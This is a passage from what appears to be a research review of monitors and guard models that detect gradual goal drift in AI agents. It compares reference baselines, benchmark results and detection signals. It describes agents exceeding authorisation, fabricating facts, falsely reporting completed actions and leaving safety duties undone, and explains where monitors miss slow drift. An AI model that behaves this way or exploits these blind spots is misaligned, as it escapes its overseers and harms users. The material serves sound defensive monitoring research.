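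Chitan reports that adding the module reduced false alarms from 5% to zero and delayed average detection from turn 4.05 to turn 4.45. Neither change is possible under the rule described, which blocks a session if either the gate or the module flags it, because a second check can only add alarms or make them earlier. The figures would make more sense if they described the module alone, though its averages for the three types of attack combine to 4.78, not 4.45. Even if the zero is correct, it comes from 40 short benign sessions, and a true rate of 7% per session could produce it by chance.

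### References that follow the agent

The weakness of an updating baseline also appears outside Chitan's equations. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated three kinds of agent drift for 300 steps each, and none of the 900 steps broke a hard rule. One monitor compared the agent with its own recent history. When the agent's use of tools drifted, this monitor's score rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 by the end because the drifted behaviour had become part of the history. A score measured against a frozen reference did not fall in this way.

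A monitor that predicts each step from the ones before it also has a moving reference. Dubey's monitor works this way and adds up the prediction errors. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five collections of runs that contained them, but it missed slow goal drift, as did every other monitor of this type that Dubey tested. Each step of a slow drift is easy to predict from the previous one, so there is little error to add up. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), the monitored system itself adapts. When a classifier adjusted quickly to new data, its errors disappeared before a conservative cumulative monitor could reach its threshold, and the monitor detected the change in under 1% of runs.

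Several compromises exist between a frozen baseline and one that follows the agent closely. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes fixed reference windows from sliding ones, which move with the data, and growing ones, which keep their starting point and add new data. If Chitan's module used the average of all turns so far as its baseline, the alarm on the slow rise would come after just over 80 turns instead of 43.

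Another option is to leave a gap between the reference period and the current day. *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China* describes two warning rules that share a threshold of three standard deviations above the average. One uses the average from one to seven days before the current day, and the other, which is more sensitive, uses the average from three to nine days before. During a steady rise, the gap puts the current value 50% further above the average, because the middle of the reference period is six days back instead of four.

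*MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation services, compares a 7-day average with a 30-day average to catch slow declines, and warns when the gap reaches one point. The two averages are centered about 11.5 days apart, so a steady decline triggers the warning only if quality falls by at least 0.087 points a day. Quality could fall by two and a half points a month indefinitely without triggering this check. Any check whose reference trails the present by a fixed time misses drift below some minimum rate.

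*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) lets its baseline move but keeps flagged events out of it until someone resolves them. This stops known anomalies from being treated as normal, but it can't stop gradual drift from being absorbed into the baseline, because each event is too small to be flagged.

Freezing the baseline can cause false alarms, because an agent's behaviour also changes during faithful work. If an agent has a risk of 0.1 while it reads and 0.4 while it edits, a baseline frozen during the reading would, with Chitan's settings, trigger an alarm four turns into the editing, and latching would make that false alarm permanent. A baseline taken from the agent's first few steps can also be wrong from the start, as it would be for the model in Ding and colleagues' study whose manner had shifted after a single step.

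A reference can also be one-way, able to rise but never fall, much like a tighten-only guard's risk level. *I Built a Policy Drift Detector for LLM Agents*, by GnomeMan4201, describes a hobby project that scores how strictly an agent words a security rule and compares each reply with the strictest wording so far. A drop of 0.15 counts as degraded and a drop of 0.30 as a failure. In one example, the agent first confirms that all endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) enforce authentication, which scores 0.95. It then says that most require it (0.75) and later that it is recommended (0.50). The last reply scores only 0.25 below the previous one but 0.45 below the strictest, so it counts as a failure.

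The project's test covered 42 sessions, 12 of which contained prompts designed to weaken the rule, so it is not evidence about runs without an attacker. The detector flagged 70% of 184 text windows from the attacks and none of 90 from ordinary sessions. Its hand-written word list covers three subjects, and an earlier version missed two of the three types of attack because it lacked their vocabulary.

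A one-way reference also becomes more prone to false alarms as a run gets longer. If a faithful agent's wording score varies randomly between 0.70 and 0.90, the peak will eventually approach 0.90. From then on, about a quarter of its replies will count as degraded, although the agent has not changed.

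## How guards perform on runs with no attacker

A brief search found no published test of a strict tighten-only guard on long runs without an attacker, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from a monitor whose record of risk mostly moves in one direction, and from studies of ordinary guards on runs that went wrong with no attacker. Most of the ordinary guards did poorly. The monitor did well, but its score probably depends more on the kind of task than on what the agent did.

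### A record that mostly moves one way

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks, most of them five to ten times, for a total of 357 runs. The tasks fell into four categories of ten: data handling, research and communication, system administration, and debugging code. The prompts asked for ordinary work, such as preparing a report or writing to a client. There was no attacker, but each task gave the agent opportunities to mishandle data.

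After each step, the monitor updates a state with three parts:

- d is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a scale of none, public, internal, sensitive and credentials.
- t is the most powerful kind of tool it has used, on a scale of reading, writing files, running code and using the network.
- r is how far its actions can be undone: fully, partly or not at all.

If the next action has the values d′, t′ and r′, the new state is

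( max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′ ).

The first two parts can only rise, like the session label that Schneider and colleagues attach to a run. The third takes the value of the latest action. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible states into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has only read sensitive data is rated mild. If it has also used the network, it is rated critical. If its latest action is irreversible as well, the run is rated violated and stays at that level.

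The risk level can fall because r can change back. For example, an agent that has read sensitive data is rated elevated after it makes an irreversible change to a file, but mild again if its next file change is reversible. The measured transitions include no such fall, so this may not have mattered in these runs.

To forecast violations, Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often runs moved between levels in a single step. These are the proportions from 2,375 steps in 285 runs:

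| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

The table defines a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. No run went from safe to violated in one step. To get there in two, a run has to pass through mild or elevated, so the chance is

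0.32 × 0.13 + 0.14 × 0.07 = 0.0416 + 0.0098 ≈ 0.05.

A run that is safe now therefore has about a 5% chance of being in violation two steps later and, by the same calculation, about a 27% chance after five steps.

The monitor uses a separate table for each category of task and raises an alarm when the forecast exceeds a threshold. The chance of a violation within five steps varied widely by category. It was 85% for communication runs at the mild level, 56% to 67% for data handling runs at every level, and below 5% at every level in the two technical categories.

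### What the 94.7% measures

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 runs they had set aside, 38 with a violation and 34 without. The monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing that model the last three actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

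The monitor's rates of 94.7% and 11.8% correspond to flagging 36 of 38 violations and 4 of 34 safe runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at anything the agent did, would probably have scored the same. In the full collection, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs counted as violations, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. The test set kept these proportions, so it should contain 20 communication runs, all in violation, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them in violation. Flagging all 40 would catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms.

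The monitor's forecasts suggest that it works much like this rule. At a threshold of 0.5, which is within the range Dhodapkar and Pishori found favourable, the forecast is above the threshold from the first step of every data-handling run and never reaches it in any technical run. The monitor's score was identical when they gave it a memory of the previous level. The average warning of 3.7 steps is less impressive if the alarm also comes near the start of faithful runs.

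The labels are also a problem because they come from the same kind of rules as the monitor's state. For 85% of steps, the tool's name and the file's sensitivity determined the label, and a language model decided the rest. Neither the labels nor the monitor accounted for an email's contents. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that an agent that properly removed private details before sending a message may still count as a violator.

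One of their examples is a request to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. An agent can hardly do this without reading customer records and sending a message, so a careful run and a careless one can receive the same label. The monitor predicts accumulated exposure to sensitive data and powerful tools, often in an agent that is doing what the user asked.

A small check with a second model fits this reading: on a subset of the tasks, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet both had violation rates of 60% in data handling and 100% in communication. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest that the structure of the task drives the result, but they had only 19 Haiku runs. In the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, however, the model also mattered, and more capable models overstepped more often.

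The runs were also short, averaging 8.3 steps with a maximum of 25. Session Risk Memory's test sessions were even shorter. Length matters because the two one-way parts can rise at most seven times in total and then stay fixed for the rest of the run.

In the finance run, reading the customer table at step 12 would raise the data part to sensitive, and editing the report would raise the tool part to writing. If the monitor classed the database correction at step 170 as another write, neither part would change. Dropping the unused column later might count as irreversible and raise the risk level to elevated, but the next reversible edit would lower it. The alarm would not depend on these changes, because tidying a report is data handling, and with a threshold of 0.5 the monitor would flag both the drifting run and the faithful one at the start.

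### Why the model predicts that every agent will fail

*SafetyDrift* also reports that every agent left unsupervised will eventually violate safety, with probability 1. This follows from how the model is built and is not a discovery about agents. Runs at every level have some path to violated, and they cannot leave the chain any other way. For example, a run at critical has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, so the chance that it has not yet violated safety after n steps is 0.93ⁿ. This is 48% after 10 steps, 2.7% after 50 and 0.07% after 100.

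What the model lacks is a level for finished work. When a real run ends safely, it simply stops adding steps to the table. Suppose that a critical run had a 7% chance of a violation at each step and a 13% chance of finishing. The chance that it ever violated would then be

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.13) = 35%.

In the experiment, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori caution that the result applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and that real agents finish and stop.

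The one-way levels alone don't produce the result either. If runs at critical always stayed there, they would never reach violated, even though no level could fall. An operator therefore can't infer from a rising risk record that harm is inevitable.

### Guard models on failures without an attacker

Another kind of guard is a language model trained to label text or actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues tested six of these guard models, along with general-purpose models, on HINTBench, their collection of 596 runs without an attacker. The runs average 24 steps. The collection contains 400 synthetic runs with a failure, 136 safe synthetic runs, and 60 reconstructions of cases from real office agents, half of them safe.

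They sort the failures into five kinds:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user did not authorise the action | The user withdraws a request to cancel a meeting, and the agent cancels it anyway |
| Capability | The tools or permissions do not support the action | The agent tries to edit a document with read-only access |
| Factual | The agent makes a claim without evidence | A hotel lookup times out, and the agent invents the address |
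| Procedural | The agent skips a necessary check | The agent sends a bank transfer without confirming the recipient |
| State | The agent loses track of what has happened | The mail server fails, and the agent reports that it sent the email |

Of the failures in HINTBench, goal failures are the closest to drift, and a procedural failure can be drift from a rule. The other types are usually mistakes. To make the synthetic failures, a model inserted one to three errors into a safe run, and three people then had to agree that the result was acceptable. The failures are therefore distinct steps. HINTBench can show how guards perform without an attacker, but not whether they catch many small changes that add up.

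The first two columns of figures below give the share of complete synthetic runs that each judge flagged as unsafe. The last two give the share flagged when the judge received only part of the run. ShieldAgent's rates follow from its published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Judge | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Unsafe runs flagged, cut at the first error | Partial safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
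| Trained people | 94.5% | 11.0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 24.3% | 40.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 40.4% | 45.0% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0% | 15.4% | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 80.5% | 74.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| AgentDoG (Llama version) | 91.5% | 86.0% | 91.3% | 78.8% |
| AgentDoG (Qwen version) | 95.8% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.5% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
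| Qwen3Guard | 1.3% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |

A guard is informative only if it flags unsafe runs much more often than safe ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference is 63 percentage points, but for every guard model it is below 10. ShieldGemma flagged one of the 400 unsafe runs. The Qwen version of AgentDoG flagged nearly all the runs, both safe and unsafe. Its accuracy was 73% only because three quarters of the runs were unsafe. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, its accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing at random.

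The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard models. The general models received a description of all five kinds of failure and an instruction to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt, while the guard models used their standard prompts. Wang and colleagues present the scores as results for off-the-shelf guards, and a guard adapted to the task might do better.

On the 60 reconstructed cases, ShieldAgent did about as well as GPT-5.5. It caught 27 of the 30 unsafe runs and raised 10 false alarms among the 30 safe ones. Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma still caught none of the unsafe runs. The sample is small and differs from the synthetic runs, so ShieldAgent needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

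The general models were best at spotting goal failures, the kind closest to drift. When Wang and colleagues asked them to point out the faulty steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 25% of goal failures, 49% of procedural failures and 64% of factual ones. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same pattern. A general model may therefore be better at noticing that an agent has exceeded its task than these overall scores suggest, at least when the excess is a single clear step.

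### Judging a run before it ends

An auditor can read a whole run, but a guard has to decide while the agent is still working. Wang and colleagues approximated the guard's situation by cutting each unsafe run right after its first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then flagged 40% of the unsafe runs, down from 87.5%, and GPT-5.5 flagged 45%, down from 85.5%. Both also flagged fewer safe runs, so part of the drop comes from a general tendency to flag unfinished runs less often. But on sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, Sonnet's accuracy still fell from 82% to 67%.

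The missing part of a run contains evidence, such as further errors and the consequences of the first one, so for a guard the drop amounts to a detection delay. Sonnet could often recognise that a run had failed, but only from something that happened after the first risky action. If that action was a bank transfer, the alarm would come too late to stop it.

A guard could ask the model again after every step, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If Sonnet had an independent 6.5% chance of flagging a faithful run at each of 24 steps, an alarm that stays on once triggered would restrict 80% of faithful runs. Successive checks share most of their text, so the real figure would be lower, though probably still well above 6.5%.

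*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) provides some direct evidence that latching an alarm can cause many false alarms. It compares four earlier monitors on the same runs and tests one of them with a rule that flags the whole run if any step looks unsafe, which is equivalent to latching the alarm. That monitor scored well on one class of unsafe runs, but it also flagged nearly all the benign runs. Each monitor used its default settings, so a stricter threshold might have reduced the false alarms.

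### Unsafe outcomes from ordinary requests

HINTBench's failures are mostly synthetic. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs agents with working tools in isolated test environments. All but 55 of its 496 tasks involve an attack. In those 55, the user makes a harmless but incomplete request, and something in the environment makes the obvious shortcut dangerous. The request might not make clear what to delete, or a long document might contain private details that the agent should leave out of its summary. A safe agent would check first, limit its actions or ask the user.

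The 12 models tested caused unsafe outcomes in about 41% of these tasks on average, ranging from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash. The same models averaged only 9% when attackers hid instructions in emails, web pages and similar material. A guard that reacts only to planted instructions can therefore miss a large group of failures. The two sets of tasks are not matched, though, so we can't conclude from these rates that ordinary requests are more dangerous than attacks.

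The rates also don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because Li and colleagues chose situations in which guessing would cause harm. Claude Opus 4.6 judged every run, including its own, which may have favoured it. As in HINTBench, most of the failures probably each result from a single bad decision.

These results are for agents without a separate guard. Li and colleagues tested three add-on defences, ClawKeeper, SecureClaw and Shield, but only on tasks with an attack, so it is unknown whether any of them would have reduced the 41%.

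Even against attacks, the defences helped only a little. Across five models, they changed the overall score by between −3.6 and +8.0 points on a 100-point scale. In one setting with hidden instructions, Shield reduced unsafe outcomes for the model GLM-5 from 9.4% to 5.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96.1% to 85.1%. A defence that blocks this much legitimate work under attack may also block some when there is no attack.

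### Duties left undone

All the guards described so far look for something the agent did. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, study necessary safety actions that an agent fails to take, which they call unfulfilled obligations. For example, an agent may be allowed to use a secret key for its task but fail to remove it afterwards. The key is then still exposed, even though every action the agent took was permitted.

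Such omissions appear to be common in coding. Feng and colleagues examined runs in which the agent's code passed its functional tests. In 57% of the GLM-5.3 runs, the agent left a safety duty undone, and in 30% it took a forbidden action. A language model labeled the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

For their main test, two software engineers checked 240 runs, half of which contained omissions. The 120 runs with omissions had 339 unfulfilled duties in total. The three existing guard models found almost none of them:

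| Model | Share of omitted duties found | Runs with omissions flagged | Runs without omissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.8% | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 5.6% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 93.3% | 20.8% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 85.8% | 10.8% |

ObligationGuard is a small model that Feng and colleagues trained for this task. It outperformed the other guard models, which suggests that they failed largely because their developers had trained them to look for forbidden actions.

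Omitted duties also became harder to find as a run went on. Across five general models, the share found was 43% when at most four actions followed the start of the earliest duty and 25% when more than 16 did. Having more duties in a run also lowered the share, and runs with more actions after that point may have contained more duties, so the number of actions may not explain the whole drop. Sixteen actions is still far fewer than the hundreds of steps in the finance run.

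Omissions are especially hard for a tighten-only guard to handle. The guard needs an event to trigger it, but a forgotten duty may produce no event until the agent tries to finish. Removing permissions at that point can also make the problem worse, because an agent that has lost write access cannot delete a key it left behind.

Feng and colleagues instead used the alarm to prompt repairs. When an agent first tried to finish, they gave it ObligationGuard's list of missing duties and let it continue. On 186 coding tasks, the share of solutions that both worked and passed the safety tests rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. The agent could make these repairs only because it still had the permissions it needed.

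### Latching a poor trigger

The guard models in these studies only return a verdict. An operator would need other software to remove permissions in response, so the models are not tighten-only guards themselves. We can therefore only infer what would happen if a tighten-only guard used one of them as its trigger, but the inference is fairly safe because keeping restrictions in place after an alarm cannot make the first alarm come earlier.

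Qwen3Guard flagged 5 of the 400 complete unsafe runs in HINTBench and 7 of the 400 that stopped at the first error. Latching preserves a verdict only after the guard has flagged a run, so a latching guard built on Qwen3Guard would still miss almost all the others. Checking after every step might catch a few more. A guard built on the Qwen version of AgentDoG would restrict almost every agent, including the faithful ones, so the operator would learn almost nothing about drift from its alarm.

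A better trigger would need both a memory of earlier actions and a record of what the user allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor that had both, removing one at a time. Without the memory of earlier actions, the monitor detected 16 of 80 violations that built up over several actions. Without the record of what the user allowed, it detected 30 of the 80, but it raised false alerts in 15 of 120 benign cases, compared with 3 when the memory was missing.

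The unsafe runs in that test were malicious, so its detection rates may not carry over to drift. The benign runs are more relevant because they show how much such a guard interferes with a faithful agent. When the full monitor could block actions that it flagged or could not classify, the number of benign runs completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other. These drops are modest, but each run replayed a fixed history up to its first critical action, so the test doesn't show how the interference would grow over hundreds of steps with a latched restriction.

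## Choosing a signal and a reference for an agent's drift

A detector for gradual drift needs a signal, which is a number it can compute at each step, and a reference to compare that number with. Researchers have proposed at least five kinds of signal, but have tested most of them on attacks. The best evidence from runs without an attacker comes from a judge model that compares an agent's tool calls with what the user asked for.

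### Similarity to fixed texts

The signal that takes the least compute measures how close a text is to prewritten examples. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1.

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, applies this to coding agents. The operator writes positive anchors, which describe good practice, and negative anchors, which describe known mistakes, such as assuming that an update worked because the server is running. Whenever the user sends a message q, the software computes

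score(q) = average cosine with the 3 closest positive anchors − average cosine with the 3 closest negative anchors.

It warns the agent if the score falls below −0.032 or if any single negative anchor is very close. For example, if the two averages are 0.50 and 0.56, the score is −0.06 and the agent gets a warning.

Wang reports the results as an AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 100 invented messages, the AUC was 0.51 when the anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and 0.79 after Wang rewrote them as first-person descriptions of tasks. Most of the remaining gains came from a better embedding model, which raised the AUC to 0.84, and ten more negative anchors, which raised it to 0.92. Wang modelled those ten anchors on messages that the system had misclassified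 in the same test, so the 0.92 does not show how well the system would do on new messages. The abstract gives 0.83 for a separate set of messages from real sessions, but the section on that test only says that Wang will publish the results later.

These tests involved no attacker, but they don't measure drift during a run because the system scores the user's messages, not the agent's actions. In the finance run, the manager sends only one message, so the system would compute one score before step 1 and none during the 400 steps that follow. An operator could instead apply the formula to a description of each tool call. Wang did not test this, and it would probably miss small changes of target. For example, "Correct the region name in the report" and "correct the region name in the database" are nearly the same sentence, but only the second breaks the manager's rule.

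### Running the agent with and without a memory

Some agents keep notes from earlier work and retrieve a few of them before acting. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, measure whether a particular note changes what the agent does. They save the agent's state just before an action and let it continue twice, once with the original notes and once after a language model has removed any suspicious instruction from one of them. Comparing the two continuations gives a score with four parts, each 0 or 1:

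memory drift score = (action, attack, violation, task).

- Action is 1 if the agent's next decision changes in its choice of tool, its arguments or the order of its calls.
- Attack is 1 if an attack succeeds with the original note but fails with the cleaned one.
- Violation is 1 if the agent breaks a policy with the original note but not with the cleaned one.
- Task is 1 if the agent fails its task with the original note but completes it with the cleaned one.

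Suppose an outdated note tells an agent to save reports in a public folder, which the company no longer allows. With the cleaned note, the agent saves the report elsewhere. It finishes the task with either version of the note. The score is (1, 0, 1, 0).

An agent can behave differently on two attempts even with identical notes, so Pan and colleagues repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result for each part. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) handles the same problem in selecting test cases by comparing five tool calls made without a memory to five made with a biased memory.

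Replaying the agent for every note is too slow during live work, so Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the four parts before the agent acts, and used the largest prediction as the note's risk. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of harmless notes, the model found between 48% and 73% of the notes that caused drift, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Such notes are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags. In one setting, about 4% of notes caused drift and the model found 55% of them. Out of 1,000 notes, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96.

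All of these tests used memories that an attacker had corrupted. In an unattacked run the attack part is always 0, but the other three parts are still meaningful, and leaving the attack part out of training reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. The method might therefore work on honest but misleading notes if trained on them. A more basic limitation is that it looks for harmful notes in memory, while the finance agent went wrong because compaction dropped a sentence. Cleaning the rest of the summary would not restore that sentence.

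### The model's internal state

As a language model reads, it represents its context internally as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, monitor these with a system called DART. It reads the hidden state h after each new piece of context, such as a user message or a tool result. From examples of harmful and harmless runs, they first find a direction u along which the hidden state tends to move when a run turns harmful. The score for piece i is the movement along that direction, and the signal is the running total:

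r(i) = [ h(i+1) − h(i) ] · u

A(t) = r(0) + r(1) + … + r(t) = [ h(t+1) − h(0) ] · u.

The intermediate states cancel out, so the total depends only on the model's current state and its starting state. The starting state, h(0), is the model's state after reading only the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. This reference is fixed, so slow drift cannot become part of it.

But ordinary work also moves the hidden state. One benchmark hides a few harmful instructions in otherwise harmless runs. In every attacked run, the running total for one model peaked before the attack began. Wang and colleagues corrected the direction u by removing the components along which harmless runs usually move. Some of these components reflected how far the run had progressed and others which tool the agent was using, so a harmless change of tool had contributed to the score before the correction.

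The correction raised the share of attacks caught on that benchmark from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%, with no false alarms. On a second benchmark, in which every user message advanced the attack, DART caught all the attacks and raised false alarms in 12% of harmless runs on average.

Both benchmarks test attacks and use harmless runs only as controls. The runs are short, averaging 6.7 pieces of context on the first benchmark. Even after the correction, each harmless piece added an average of 0.91 to the total for one model. That adds up to about 6 over a run of that length, but would reach 364 over 400 pieces if the average held. A threshold set on short runs could then flag every long one. There is also no reason to expect an agent that tidies a database too eagerly to move in a direction learned from attacks. Someone would have to find a new direction using examples of drift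 that happened without an attack.

### Written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads this text can catch a plan while there is still time to stop it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a monitor for financial firms. They embed samples of reasoning from an agent that has passed its checks, at least 500 for the riskiest agents, and call the result the Golden Path. The monitor measures how far the agent's current reasoning has moved from it. They argue that an agent's outputs can stay the same while its reasons for them change, which a monitor that checks only outputs would miss.

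Narayanan and Nagaraj's evidence is a simulation of 17 agents, so it shows that the statistics work under their assumptions, not that real agents' reasoning behaves this way. A common way to set the threshold is to split the reference samples in half and measure how far apart the halves are. In the simulation, a threshold set this way flagged about 90% of the normal high-risk agents. They attribute this to sample size. An average of 25 samples typically strays about three times as far by chance as an average of 250, so a threshold that suits large samples is too strict for small ones. They fixed the problem by setting the threshold with the same calculation that the live monitor uses.

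An agent's reasoning can also make drift look sensible. When the finance agent corrects a region name in the database, it may truthfully write that the change will make the totals agree. Such an explanation can mislead a monitor even if the agent isn't being deceptive.

### A judge that knows the request

A judge model can compare each step directly with the request. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector called AlignmentCheck, which shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far. The model decides whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. This test also suits drift because it doesn't depend on whether an attacker was involved.

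Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar judge, which Anthropic tested on real cases of overreach. The judge is a model that approves or blocks a coding agent's riskier tool calls in place of the user. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the judge to a bad decision, and removes tool results because attackers can plant text in them. The judge was worse at catching overreach when it received both. A quick check flags suspicious calls, and the judge then reasons about them before deciding.

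The judge missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, but none of the other systems here has results on real failures that happened without an attacker.

Over a faithful run with 400 judged calls, the chance of at least one false block would be 80% if the blocks were independent. False blocks are tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually needs only one retry after a block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the system goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A guard that imposed a lasting restriction after every block would restrict most long runs.

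The judge needs to see the user's request, but it can misread it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. When Anthropic left out the user's messages, the judge missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

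Auto mode can miss gradual drift because edits to files inside the project folder skip the judge. An agent could rewrite a project through hundreds of small edits without the judge evaluating any of them. But the judge would evaluate the finance agent's changes to an outside database.

The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* keeps a running score instead of judging each action separately. A language model lists what the task requires, then describes each step in fixed fields. Rules convert these fields into three numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how far the agent has departed from its authorised role, its goal and its evidence. The monitor accumulates these numbers over the run. On attacks that used only ordinary tools, single-step measures reached an AUC of at most 0.73, while whole-run scores on the three dimensions reached 0.97 to 0.99. Some of this gain may come from better choices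 about what to measure rather than from looking at the whole run.

With its two larger models, the live monitor's F1 score, which reflects both missed drift and false alarms, was above 0.93 on all three test sets. However, the threat model assumes an attacker is steering the agent, and each drifting run departs from a faithful one at a marked step. Drift was harder to detect when the agent left requirements unmet or carried on after finishing, because detection then depended on whether an outside observer could tell that the task was complete.

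*AgentDrift* (2026) is a collection of runs that attackers tried to hijack by planting instructions, so despite its title, it doesn't test drift without an attacker. Its results suggest that small departures are much harder to catch than large ones, since a simple baseline detected 88.0% of full hijacks but only 8.2% of partial ones.

The signals also differ in what they cost:

| Signal | What it requires | Cost in use | Main test |
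|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to anchor texts | Hand-written anchors | 0.16 seconds per message | Invented messages, no attacker |
| Effect of a memory | Many paired replays for training | About 1.5 seconds per task | Attacks |
| Internal state | Access to the model's internals, and a new direction for each model | 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step | Attacks, with harmless controls |
| Written reasoning | Readable reasoning and hundreds of samples | Embedding each new sample | Simulation |
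| Judge model | The user's messages and the tool calls | One or two model calls per judged action | Real overreach and ordinary use |

### What to compare the signal with

A poor reference can make any of these signals unreliable. Suppose the finance agent's steps divide as in the table below. It mostly reads for the first 50 steps, then begins to edit the report, as it should. From step 151, edits to the database gradually replace edits to the report.

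Each of the last three columns gives the blocks' distance from a different reference. When the reference is the first 50 steps or the previous block, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the percentages. The third reference is a declared scope that lets the agent read anything and edit only the report, and the distance is the share of steps outside that scope.

| Steps | Reading | Editing report | Editing database | From first 50 steps | From previous block | From scope |
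|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| 51–100 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 101–150 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 151–200 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 201–250 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 251–300 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 301–350 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 351–400 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

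With an alarm threshold of 15%, comparing the agent's behavior with either its first 50 steps or the previous block raises a false alarm when the agent switches from reading to editing. After that, the distance from the first 50 steps stays at 70% whether the agent is editing the report or the database, so it can't be used to detect the drift. The distance from the previous block never exceeds 10% during the drift, because the reference drifts along with the agent. Only the comparison with the scope avoids the false alarm and still detects the drift, in steps 201–250. A rule against any edit outside the scope would raise an alarm at step 170.

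*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) helps explain why a change of subtask is a poor sign of drift. An agent normally works through a series of temporary subgoals, and goal drift occurs when one of them comes to dominate the overall goal, even though each action may be locally reasonable. Moving on to the next subgoal is therefore healthy, and failing to move on may be a sign of drift.

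The original instruction is the easiest reference to obtain, and the agent cannot change it. But it is usually short, so someone has to interpret it, and it goes out of date when the user asks for something else. A monitor also has to store its own copy, since compaction may remove the instruction from the agent's context.

Using the first steps of the run as the reference requires no preparation, but those steps may cover only one subtask, and the agent may already have drifted by then. To avoid that drift, DART takes its reference before the agent has done any work.

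Earlier successful runs can show how an agent normally moves between reading, editing and checking. But the capable agents that Cao and colleagues tested often took forbidden actions on tasks they completed, so a detector that used every successful run as its reference would treat those breaches as normal. The reference runs also become outdated when a provider updates the model. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat such an update as a reason to change an agent's approval status.

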